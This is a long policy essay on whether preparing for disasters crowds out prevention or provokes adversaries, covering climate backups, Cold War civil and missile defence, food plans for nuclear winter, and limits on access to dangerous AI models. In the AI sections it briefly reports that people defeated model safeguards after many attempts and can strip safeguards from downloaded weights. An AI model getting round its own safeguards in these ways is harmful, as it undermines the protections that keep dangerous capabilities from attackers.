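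Some studies support this worry. Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR)*, surveyed 984 American adults. Those who read about certain kinds of carbon removal felt less threatened by climate change, which indirectly lowered their support for cutting emissions. A later study, *Moral hazard or not*, examined whether the mixed results in this research depend on how researchers describe the technology and the effects of climate change. According to a review by Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, the study found no moral hazard from carbon removal.

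Results for solar geoengineering are also mixed. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite one American study in which reading about geoengineering lowered support for mitigation, a German one in which it made people more willing to pay for mitigation, and another that found no effect on willingness to pay taxes. Cherry et al. (2021) found in *Does solar geoengineering crowd-out climate change mitigation* that telling Americans about the technology increased support for a national carbon tax. This may be because people take climate change more seriously when they hear that scientists are considering such a drastic response.

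Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo suspected that differences in method caused some of the disagreement. In their experiment, 2,284 Americans read three short texts on different topics without knowing that the study was about climate change. One group's texts included a description of solar geoengineering, a second group's included one of ordinary ways to cut emissions, and a third group's didn't mention climate. The second group let the researchers separate the effect of reading about geoengineering from the effect of just thinking about the climate.

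Participants could then donate money they had earned in the experiment to climate charities and click on links to petitions. They also stated whether they supported a carbon tax and whether they intended to reduce their own emissions. Reading about geoengineering had no significant effect on any of these actions or answers, and further tests indicated that any real effect was too small to matter. The stakes were low, since participants had less than 50 pence to donate.

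Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, tested whether learning about geoengineering changes people's engagement with cutting emissions. They ran the test on Facebook with about 340,000 people and found little effect in either direction. Wagner says in Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024) that extreme descriptions of geoengineering can move people either way, but sensible ones do not. *Navigating Plan C*, from the solar geoengineering information service SRM360, describes a study in which support for cutting emissions fell when researchers presented geoengineering as a great solution that needed little else, but not when they presented it as a risky addition to emission cuts.

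The recent large experiments make it unlikely that accurate information about solar geoengineering greatly reduces public support for cutting emissions. They are weaker evidence about the effects of exaggerated claims or years of advertising. They did not test respirators or food stores, but a short, accurate announcement about either would probably have a similarly small effect on support for prevention.

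### Why the games and the surveys disagree

The laboratory games found strong crowding out, but most recent surveys found little. These results are compatible because the surveys test whether a backup makes people care less about prevention, while the games test whether people stop paying for prevention once they can protect themselves. Players in the games could buy complete protection at a known price, and every unit they spent on it was a unit they could not contribute to prevention. Survey respondents who read about solar geoengineering cannot buy it, and they pay nothing when they say they support a carbon tax.

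The type of backup also matters. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, groups played a game in which they had to contribute to avoid dangerous climate change. Adding solar geoengineering as an option raised their average contributions. Players could not use solar geoengineering to protect only some members of the group. Some may also have contributed more to avoid a technology they disliked.

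Neither method reveals much about governments and companies. Olaf Corry (2025), commenting on *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions*, objected that public opinion may not decide whether emission cuts go ahead. Wagner likewise expects vested interests to matter much more. An oil company could cite carbon removal as a reason to delay regulation even if no voter had changed their mind. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a game in which players acting as citizens showed no moral hazard, but players acting as policymakers partly expected citizens to show it. Politicians might therefore avoid preparing, or talking about preparation, because they expect a public reaction that would not occur.

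*Is carbon removal delaying emission reductions?* (2023), a review, found that researchers commonly recognise crowding out in economic models, and that the wider disagreement about it arises partly because they define it differently. Markusson et al. add that the debate has stayed mostly abstract, with few studies of how carbon removal affects emission cuts in particular places.

*The Geoengineering Put* (2026) models why the reliability of a backup matters. Solar geoengineering hides the warming effect of carbon dioxide but leaves the gas in the air, so the warming would return if the programme stopped. If everyone is certain the programme will continue, governments set a lower carbon tax, and research into clean energy and carbon removal declines. If the programme might stop, research into carbon removal recovers strongly, because only removal can reduce the carbon dioxide that would make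 stopping dangerous. Under the model's standard assumptions, geoengineering holds back removal research until carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million. The level today is about 430.

People therefore have more reason to invest in prevention when they know their backup might fail. This is another reason to test preparations and publish the results. A country that learns its respirators would protect workers for only three months has a stronger reason to keep paying for laboratory inspections than one that believes it is safe.

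### Competition for money and attention

Crowding out in budgets is hard to measure. SRM360's *Facts and Myths* explains that nobody can observe a world without adaptation, so nobody knows whether growing attention to it has slowed emission cuts. Expert opinion does not settle the question for solar geoengineering either. Only 29 researchers responded to SRM360's *Emissions survey* from November 2025, and they disagreed about whether the technology would delay or speed up progress on emissions.

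The amounts of money suggest a limit to how much adaptation spending could crowd out prevention. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* put international public funding for adaptation in developing countries at $26 billion in 2023. The International Energy Agency expected the world to invest about $2.2 trillion in clean energy in 2025. Even if all $26 billion had come out of clean energy, it would have reduced that investment by only about 1%. This comparison leaves out what countries spend on adaptation at home, and competition could be much stronger within a single foreign-aid budget.

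Bill Gates discussed this competition between preparation and prevention in *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, a memo he published in October 2025, shortly before the annual UN climate conference. He argued that climate change would hurt poor people most but would not end humanity, and that a focus on near-term emission targets was drawing resources away from better ways to improve lives, such as health care and farming. He was worried about prevention crowding out preparation. The economist Jeffrey Sachs replied that there was no reason to set reducing poverty against changing the energy system.

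President Trump treated the memo as an admission that Gates had been wrong about climate change. Gates, who still wanted emissions to fall to zero, said this was a misreading. The episode shows that opponents of prevention can use an argument for preparation to support their position, whatever its author intended. It is not evidence that any government moved money from prevention to preparation.

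Some of the most neglected ways to prevent engineered pandemics cost so little that they need not compete with preparation for funding. For example, 1% of what *The Four Pillars* proposes to spend on American respirators would more than double the budget of the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. A government that funds one and not the other is making a political choice, because it could easily find the money for both.

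Officials' attention may be scarcer than money. A health ministry has few senior officials, and a minister can push only a few bills through parliament each year. A plan can also lead officials to dismiss options as impossible, as Britain's influenza strategy did with containment. A government that came to regard a catastrophe as inevitable could neglect prevention in the same way.

### Making preparation and prevention support each other

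Politicians often answer these worries by promising to do both. *Beyond ‘doing both’* (2026) criticises this phrase in discussions of carbon removal. If nobody explains what doing both means or how to achieve it, the promise does little to stop removal from delaying emission cuts. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, suggest more concretely that governments could set separate, compulsory targets for cutting emissions and for removing carbon, so that a company could not count one towards the other.

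Separate targets would suit pandemics too. A parliament could fund laboratory inspections and respirator stockpiles in different laws, and require the health ministry to report on each. The ministry then couldn't pay for more respirators by employing fewer inspectors. A future parliament could still cut the inspection budget, but the cut would be visible.

Some measures serve both preparation and prevention. For example, the genetic sequences that a city collects from wastewater might also help investigators recognise an engineered pathogen. Filtering a laboratory's exhaust air protects its neighbours from an accident and keeps the accident from becoming an outbreak. Spending on such measures adds to prevention even when officials budget for it as preparation.

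Countries can also make access to shared preparations depend on support for prevention, much as the Montreal Protocol linked trade to membership. In the example of ten countries, the five with stockpiles stopped paying $0.6 billion a year each for a programme that was worth only $0.5 billion to each. Suppose the ten countries ran a joint warehouse that was cheaper than separate national ones, and opened it only to those that paid for the programme. If the warehouse saved each of the five more than $0.1 billion a year, they would do better to keep paying, and the countries without stockpiles would keep the programme's protection.

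## How adversaries react to preparation

People planning an attack can see preparations and adjust to them, whereas an earthquake does not grow stronger because a city has reinforced its buildings. Attackers may choose another target or weapon, use more force, or strike before the preparations are complete. They may also give up if the attack no longer seems worth the effort.

An adversary's reaction to preparation depends on why it has held back so far. A cult that wants mass death may respond to a stockpile of respirators by looking for a pathogen that spreads through food or water. But the respirators cannot weaken deterrence, because fear of retaliation was not restraining the cult. A nuclear-armed state, by contrast, may hold back mainly out of fear for its own cities.

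### How protection can look like a threat

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening harm that the attacker would find unacceptable. When two nuclear powers face each other, the argument against protecting civilians is based on deterrence.

1. Each state refrains from attacking because the other could destroy its cities in return.
2. Shelters or missile defences in one state would reduce the damage from that retaliation.
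3. The other state can then no longer be sure that fear will restrain its rival.
4. It builds more weapons to restore its threat or, in a crisis, considers striking first.

Suppose state B could kill 40 million people in state A by retaliating. A builds shelters that would halve the toll, and B responds by doubling its arsenal. If deaths rise in proportion to the number of weapons, the toll returns to 40 million, and both states have spent money without changing it. If war comes too suddenly for anyone to reach the shelters, the toll rises to 80 million.

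The pressure to strike first comes from fear of being struck. Suppose B's leaders expect to lose 100 million people if A attacks first, but 60 million if B attacks first, because B's strike would destroy some of A's weapons. If they cared only about how many of their own people died, they would attack once they thought an attack by A was more than 60% likely. In ordinary times they would put the chance far lower. But if A started evacuating its cities during a crisis, their estimate could rise quickly.

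The third step is the weakest, because a government that expects to lose 20 million people instead of 40 million still has an overwhelming reason not to start a war. But B's leaders have to judge how A's leaders think, and may prefer to assume the worst.

### Herman Kahn's case for civil defence

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American research institute RAND, was the best-known advocate of civil defence, the protection of civilians in war. *How Many Can Be Saved* (Kahn, 1959) argued that all-out nuclear war would be a limited catastrophe and would not inevitably destroy both sides, as was commonly believed. The size of the catastrophe might depend sharply on what governments had done beforehand. Kahn thought that for at least the next ten or fifteen years, feasible defences could come close to preserving a semblance of pre-war society.

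Kahn's case for better protection was partly about insurance, since a war might start unintentionally, and partly about coercion. In a magazine extract from his lectures, he distinguished deterring a direct attack on the United States from deterring extreme provocations elsewhere, such as an attack on Western Europe. If the United States could not survive Soviet retaliation, its promise to fight for its allies would not be believable. He compared this vulnerability to a nonaggression treaty with the Soviet Union, guaranteed by almost 200 million American hostages. With better protection, an American president could resist Soviet threats over Berlin and make credible threats in return.

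Kahn therefore wanted civil defence partly because it would help give the United States a credible capability to start a nuclear war, which his critics feared. Both sides could agree that protection made nuclear threats more believable, but they disagreed about whether this would make Soviet leaders more cautious or more frightened.

Wohlstetter (2010), in the collection of extracts *Herman Kahn*, quotes Kahn's warning against forces that look "trigger-happy". According to Kahn, almost all experts on the Soviet Union agreed that its leaders might strike if they believed they were preventing an American attack. He advised against making an enemy more insecure than necessary, or too comfortable. That advice is hard to follow because a country building shelters does not control how dangerous they look to others.

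### What Americans knew about Soviet civil defence

The Soviet Union had a much larger civil-defence programme than the United States. According to the CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978), it employed more than 100,000 people full-time. Hardened command posts could hold nearly all of the roughly 110,000 political leaders, managers and civil-defence staff, but blast shelters could hold perhaps 10% to 20% of the urban population. Most people in cities could survive only by evacuating, which would take two or three days, or up to a week in the largest cities.

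The CIA simulated an American retaliation immediately after a Soviet first strike. With a few hours or less to prepare, the Soviet Union would suffer well over 100 million casualties. A few days would cut that by more than half, mostly through evacuation, and a week or more could reduce it to the low tens of millions. But the simulation assumed that American forces stayed at their everyday level of alert while Soviet cities emptied. The analysts acknowledged that an opponent might respond by raising its readiness.

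Another study, by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, examined what the United States could do in response. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reproduced by Atomic Archive, summarises the study's findings.

| American response to a Soviet evacuation | Estimated Soviet deaths |
|---|---|
| Does not aim at the evacuees | 25–35 million |
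| Aims at the evacuees | About 50 million |
| Also uses reserve weapons, exploding them at ground level to spread fallout | 70–85 million |

Blast shelters alone might have cut deaths by a fifth, but the United States could have cancelled that benefit by aiming more weapons at cities. The Agency assumed that one-third to two-thirds of evacuees would have little protection from fallout, but other analysts thought evacuees could protect themselves better. A study by the aircraft maker Boeing estimated that an American attack would kill about 27% of the Soviet population if city-dwellers walked away from the cities for a day but did not dig shelters, and about 4% if they did dig them. The Agency's highest figures also depended on American leaders aiming to kill civilians, and adding weapons to an arsenal does not by itself imply that aim.

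The CIA concluded that civil defence would not embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack, because they could not be confident that it would work. This was a judgement about intentions, which no simulation could test. The same uncertainty could still worry the United States, because cautious American planners had reason to assume that Soviet shelters would work.

### American evacuation plans and the doctors' campaign

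In the mid-1970s, American officials began planning for "crisis relocation," moving people from likely targets to rural "host" areas. The plan was cheap in peacetime because most of the spending would begin only when leaders ordered people to move. Missiles would arrive too soon for an evacuation to start after their launch. Planners therefore relied on an intense crisis to give them several days' warning, as Atomic Archive explains. The government would have to evacuate its cities just when Soviet leaders were watching for signs of an attack.

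In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed a seven-year civil-defence programme costing $4.2 billion. Its official purposes included saving lives and helping to deter a Soviet attack. The Center for Defense Information's *President Reagan's Civil Defense Program* (1982) described it instead as support for plans to "fight, survive and win" a nuclear war.

Officials' remarks made the plans look reckless. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy under secretary of defense, told a reporter that people could dig a hole and cover it with doors and three feet of earth. "Everyone's going to make it if there are enough shovels to go around," he said. TIME's *Dig a Hole* also describes a plan for Washington under which drivers with odd-numbered licence plates would wait for those with even-numbered plates to leave. When a Senate subcommittee summoned Jones to explain, the Pentagon sent another official, Richard Perle,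 who insisted that preparing for an attack did not mean the government was doing less to prevent one.

Doctors led much of the opposition. Since the early 1960s, some had argued that medicine could not prepare for nuclear war, because an attack would destroy hospitals and kill or injure many of their staff. Their main fear was that civil-defence plans created an illusion of readiness, but their objection also bore on provocation, because people who believed they could survive a nuclear war might be more willing to risk one. *Global Environmental Change* traces how the doctors' articles and meetings led to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, an organisation of 135,000 clinicians that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. In Dissent's *The Lie of “Crisis Relocation”*, a critic of Reagan's strategy claimed that virtually the entire scientific and medical community had dismissed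 relocation.

Supporters of civil defence disagreed with the critics and thought the danger lay in neglecting it. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984) complained that American policymakers had treated protecting civilians as heresy because they believed the balance of terror required both populations to be vulnerable. The Soviet Union had given civil defence high priority for a decade.

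The American programme never became effective enough to test either view. According to GAO's *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984), a review by Congress's auditor, Congress provided about 63% of the money the agency requested for the first two years. By late 1983, planners had completed 1,489 of the 3,135 initial relocation plans they needed, and had given little emphasis to the major cities, where the plans could have saved the most lives. Only 39 local governments had formally rejected relocation by June 1982, but the others had done little to make the plans workable. A later budget cut apparently ended crisis relocation, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?*

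Such a programme offers little protection, so by the break-even rule even a small rise in the chance of war could have cancelled its benefit. Nobody knows whether the programme raised that chance.

### Why the superpowers limited missile defence

Missile defence is also preparation, because it reduces the harm from an attack that has already begun. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in the 1960s, advised against building a system to protect American cities from a heavy Soviet attack. McNamara expected the Soviet Union to respond with more offensive weapons, so the risk of an attack would be no lower and the damage from one would not fall meaningfully.

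McNamara illustrated the argument with a war in which the United States struck first. If the United States had a $10 billion missile defence and the Soviet Union had not reacted to it, about 70 million Soviet citizens and 15 million Americans would die. He argued that Soviet planners could not accept that imbalance and would rebuild their forces until they could again kill about 80 million Americans. In a 1967 speech, he called this an "action-reaction phenomenon" (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967).

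A defence can increase the damage if the other side overestimates it. Suppose a state wants 50 warheads to reach their targets. If it believes a new defence will stop 90% of warheads, it will build 500. If the defence actually stops only 20%, 400 will get through. The defender would have been better off without the system, unless its rival would have built more weapons anyway.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was meant to prevent such a race. It banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two protected areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors in each (U.S. Department of State, 1972). It also banned interceptors based at sea, in the air or in space. According to the preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), limits on defences would help curb the race in offensive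 weapons and make nuclear war less likely.

The results do not settle whether that reasoning was right. Both superpowers added thousands of warheads in the decade after they signed, so limiting defences did not stop the arms race, though they might have added even more without the treaty. The United States withdrew in 2002, and in 2018 President Putin presented several new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as an answer to American missile defences. But a government may cite a rival's defences to justify weapons it already wanted.

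### Reactions to Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the whole United States against missile attack, later named Golden Dome. In May he said it would cost $175 billion. The plan includes interceptors in space, which the ABM Treaty would have banned.

China and Russia issued a joint statement that month calling the project deeply destabilising, and China urged the United States to abandon it. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder. He called it a sovereign matter for the United States but said it would require talks on nuclear stability. In September Putin offered to keep observing the limits in New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, for a year after it expired. But he warned that American missile defences, especially interceptors in space, could undo the offer. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

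These statements show that the old argument still shapes diplomacy, but they are weaker evidence that Golden Dome has made either arsenal larger. By American estimates, China's arsenal had passed 600 warheads in 2024, after several years of rapid growth. That growth can't be a response to a programme announced in 2025, though earlier American defences may have contributed. China has more reason to react than Russia, because an interceptor system too small to stop a Russian attack might still stop much of a smaller Chinese one.

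### Food plans and the fear of nuclear winter

Food plans for nuclear winter could weaken one restraint on nuclear arsenals, the fear that a war would starve people far from the fighting. Mikhail Gorbachev said that studies of nuclear winter were one reason for reducing the Soviet arsenal. If governments could feed the survivors, future leaders might feel less need to keep arsenals small.

Denkenberger and colleagues tried to measure this moral hazard in *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. Their calculation starts with the discovery of nuclear winter, which raised the expected death toll of a nuclear war from hundreds of millions to billions, an increase they put at about 1,000%. Arsenals then shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended. Since the weapons removed would have hit less populated places, they estimate the potential damage fell by only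 about 10%.

Dividing 10% by 1,000% gives an elasticity of 0.01, so each 1% change in the expected toll changes the potential damage by 0.01% in the opposite direction. They conclude that moral hazard would cancel about 1% of the benefit of food plans. To allow for uncertainty, one version of their cost-effectiveness model uses an average of 4%, with a range of 1% to 10%. The other uses 0.4%, because the Soviet Union's financial collapse also helps explain the cuts. If food plans would otherwise save a billion people, they would still save 960 million after a 4% loss.

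The 1% figure depends on an awkward use of percentages, because a tenfold rise is an increase of about 1,000% but reversing it is a decrease of only 90%. If fear of a tenfold larger toll reduced the potential damage by 10%, removing that fear might undo the reduction, making the damage about 11% larger.

An increase of that size would not outweigh the benefit of food plans that worked well, but it could cancel the benefit if leaders trusted the plans and they then saved few people. Larger arsenals would also kill more people through blast and fire, and food could not save them.

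A more basic objection is that leaders who fear famine less may be less restrained in using nuclear weapons, not only in building them. Denkenberger and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone deciding whether to launch would give much thought to countries outside the war. But if food plans led leaders to see nuclear war as survivable, those leaders might take more risks in the years before a crisis, or feel less bound by the taboo against using the weapons. The history of arsenal sizes can't measure this effect, and nobody knows how much of the 20% cut resulted from fear of nuclear winter.

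Some evidence suggests that fear of nuclear winter is a weak restraint. *Should we be spending no less on alternate foods* points out that arsenals remained large enough to cause one even after leaders knew about the danger. A commenter there compared food plans to missile shields, which an enemy can overcome with an obvious countermeasure. The comparison is only partly convincing. An enemy that relies on deterrence has a reason to restore its ability to destroy a rival's cities, but much less reason to restore the danger of a global famine, which would also threaten its own people and allies.

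### Preparations that are less likely to provoke

Helping countries outside a war is among the least provocative ways to prepare. A plan to feed people in Brazil or Kenya during a nuclear winter would not protect Washington or Moscow from retaliation, so it gives neither government much reason to think the other is planning an attack. Such a plan might slightly reduce leaders' reluctance to harm bystanders, but the bystanders would gain a great deal. Many of them would regard the war as somebody else's quarrel, as Kahn observed of people in neutral countries.

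Preparations that also protect against natural disasters are easier to explain. A country can stock food or plan new crops to prepare for volcanic eruptions, and invite its rivals to do the same. Sharing the results with them makes it harder to mistake the work for an attempt to gain a military advantage.

The timing of preparations also matters, because a sudden evacuation might reveal a government's current intentions, while respirators stored for years do not. Atomic Archive notes that some Soviet preparations short of evacuation would have been more ambiguous, and the United States could have seen them as a precaution against attack. Measures that need no last-minute action avoid much of this problem.

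Broad protection against biological weapons arouses less suspicion than protection against a single one. If a government suddenly vaccinated its soldiers against one rare pathogen, its rivals might suspect that it planned to use that pathogen. Cleaner air in schools and offices gives them much less reason for suspicion, because it also reduces colds and influenza.

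## Limiting access to AI or preparing for its misuse

Some AI models can already break into computer networks, and future ones may help people build biological weapons. Governments could try to prevent such misuse through nonproliferation, which means limiting who has access to a dangerous technology. Whether it could work for AI as well as it has for nuclear weapons depends largely on how many people will be able to obtain a dangerous model, and how soon.

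### The case for nonproliferation

States can deter one another by threatening retaliation, but terrorists are harder to deter. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) therefore propose limiting terrorists' capabilities with controls on AI chips, on trained models and on what users can do with those models.

Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from terrorists and small hostile states. Sellers would need a licence that identified the chips and their buyer, owners would report resales, and inspectors would check that the chips were in their recorded locations. A chip can estimate its position by timing signals from known landmarks, so it could switch itself off if someone smuggled it abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to reduce smuggling but not end it. They think it worthwhile because the computing power used to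 make a model has a correlation of over 95% with its scores on standard tests.

Information security protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model, remove its safeguards and share it, and nobody can recall the copies. Hendrycks and colleagues think companies could protect weights from terrorists and rogue employees, but not from the most capable intelligence agencies. They also want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

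AI security covers safeguards on models that the public can use. Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities before giving them access to sensitive abilities. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, some models' safeguards had withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass them before one succeeded. These safeguards are useful for a model on a company's own servers, but not for one whose weights anyone can download and alter.

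At first, this plan needs cooperation from only a few actors. A handful of companies make the best chips and train the best models, and neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to have them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent the American programme that helped secure uranium and chemical weapons in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. But the controls, like the screening of DNA orders by a few suppliers, work only while no one can get around them.

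### Why the number of actors grows

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, accepts that AI could help terrorists kill thousands or millions of people, but argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that controls cannot stop the spread of dangerous models for long. Although the world's best model keeps getting more expensive to train, the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. A government that only wants to monitor the most advanced projects can watch a few enormous computing clusters. But to stop novices from getting help to engineer smallpox, it has to control everyone who can afford a model with that ability.

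To illustrate how AI differs from nuclear weapons, Toner imagines that engineers keep finding ways to make a bomb from less uranium. Governments could begin by tracking large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

If the cost of reaching a dangerous capability started at $1 billion and halved every six months, it would fall to about $1 million after five years and $1,000 after ten. Perhaps ten companies could pay $1 billion, while many thousands of companies, universities and criminal groups could pay $1 million. If each actor has a 99.9% chance of holding back, the chance that they all do falls from 99% for ten actors to less than one in 20,000 for ten thousand. The halving time is only an illustration, but Toner thinks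 a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good laptop a couple of years later. If someone publishes a model's weights, other people can use it without paying for training.

Hendrycks and colleagues' evidence about computing power does not refute this objection. At any given time, more computing power tends to produce a better model, but developers may need much less of it next year to match this year's best model.

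Toner proposes preparing for a dangerous capability during the adaptation buffer, the time between its appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. Governments could use this time to help power companies and hospitals improve their security, and software makers could use the best models to strengthen widely used programs. Toner's suggestions for biology include respirator stockpiles and early-warning systems, which governments would want for any pandemic. Toner cautions that these suggestions are sketches by a non-specialist.

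Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by recognising sooner that it is coming. Toner therefore supports keeping new models private for a time, and thinks many advocates of nonproliferation want little more than that. Much of the dispute is about whether controls should last a year or two or continue indefinitely. Hendrycks and colleagues' proposed ban on publishing virologist-level models has no end date.

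### How long the buffer lasts

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones range from about three to seven months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already achieved. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used two other measures, a general index of abilities and the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked only at computer security.

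| Comparison | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |
| General index of abilities (Mozilla) | About 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | About 4.4 months |
| Computer security (Barry) | 6–7 months |

The security figure is the most relevant to hacking and also the longest, but it may shrink. According to Mozilla's figures, closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, but the length is doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Such extrapolations are unreliable because a single new closed model can widen the gap again.

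The time available for preparation can be shorter or longer than these lags. It would end early if someone stole a model's weights or its safeguards failed. But an attacker who downloads a large model still needs computers to run it and some skill in using it. Good forecasts can also let defenders start preparing before the first dangerous model exists.

In early 2025 OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. At any of the lags in the table, the buffer would have ended well before December 2026, but the target date for stocking 30 million American respirators is the end of 2027.

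How much a buffer helps depends on how quickly defenders use it. Suppose every computer system in a country starts with a weakness that AI can exploit, and the number of exposed systems halves at regular intervals.

| Time to halve the number exposed | Still exposed after 6 months | After 9 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| 6 months | 50% | 35% | 25% |
| 12 months | 71% | 59% | 50% |
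| 24 months | 84% | 77% | 71% |

Doubling the length of the buffer has the same effect as doubling the speed of repair, but delay helps little if nobody uses it to make repairs. For a country that needs a year to fix half its systems, extending the buffer from six months to nine would reduce the share of systems still exposed from 71% to 59%. Working twice as fast would reduce it to 50% without any extension.

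### One chokepoint or many defenders

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Developers already know the main techniques for building AI, and there is no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the controls, and the damage would be greater in a society that had relied on them and neglected its other defences.

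Kapoor and Narayanan also expect enforcement to become more demanding. To keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps license each new release. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this with the US government's attempts in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which officials feared would help criminals. The government eventually lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

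Their other example is software that automatically searches for security flaws. Such tools have long been far faster than people at some of this work, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that teenagers could once bring down major websites. A society can recover from a period like that and learn from it, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions while society was still adjusting. These examples are therefore stronger evidence about cyberattacks than about biological weapons.

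Resilience is also hard to coordinate. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it needs action and investment from "a much wider set of actors" than nonproliferation does. Legislatures have to provide money, agencies have to work together, and thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies have to improve their security. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the US federal government is good at this kind of work, and think restrictions on AI companies appeal to politicians partly because the president can impose them alone.

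Preparing for AI misuse can need many contributors without needing every one of them, so it doesn't necessarily reverse the usual argument for preparation, which is that it requires fewer actors to cooperate. If 10,000 hospitals each have a 90% chance of securing their networks, about 9,000 will be secure, and their patients benefit even though the other 1,000 fail. Limiting access needs every developer to hold back, because a dangerous model published by one is available to everybody. If 10,000 developers could each publish such a model and each has a 90% chance of holding back, about 1,000 will publish. Even if each had a 99.99% chance of holding back, on average one would publish.

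Resilience to AI misuse is mostly an aggregate-effort good, because each organisation's protection adds to the total. Nonproliferation becomes a weakest-link good once many people can build or publish dangerous models, because any one of them can undermine it. The distinction is less clear where organisations depend on one another. A well-protected hospital may still have to close if its electricity supplier has not secured its network.

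Kapoor and Narayanan have since founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani to work on these problems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think controls on models cannot be enough. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but criticise people who treat preserving existing institutions unchanged as a goal in itself. They think institutions need serious reform to keep doing their jobs.

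### Preventive measures that count as resilience

Lists of resilience measures often include preventive ones. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* all include screening DNA orders. Screening stops a would-be attacker from obtaining the genetic material for a pathogen, so it lowers the chance of a release but doesn't protect people once a pathogen is spreading. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the same practice as a model for AI safeguards. Those safeguards would apply before someone gets help from AI, while DNA screening applies later, when that person tries to make a weapon.

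By screening orders, DNA companies provide a later barrier that can stop an attacker regardless of which AI model they used, or whether they used one at all. But screening depends on every supplier, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't check. The argument that resilience needs many contributors but not all of them therefore doesn't apply to screening.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. For fraudulent emails written by AI, avoidance could mean enforcing laws against fraud, defence could mean better spam filters, and remedy could mean compensating victims. Avoidance is prevention and remedy is preparation, but defence could be either, because a spam filter, like a respirator, can prevent one person's loss while only limiting the damage to the country.

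### Cyber defence in 2026

Defenders had a chance to use an adaptation buffer in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. The same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In June, the research institute Epoch AI judged that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

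Restricted access did not last long. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. From then on, the public's access to these abilities depended mainly on the safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan describe Project Glasswing as "important but insufficient" because schools, hospitals and small government agencies also need help with their defences.

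Defenders fixed a great deal of software. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June. In November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the project that maintains Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. These totals include flaws found without Mythos Preview, so they do not show how much Project Glasswing contributed. A patch also protects only the computers on which someone installs it.

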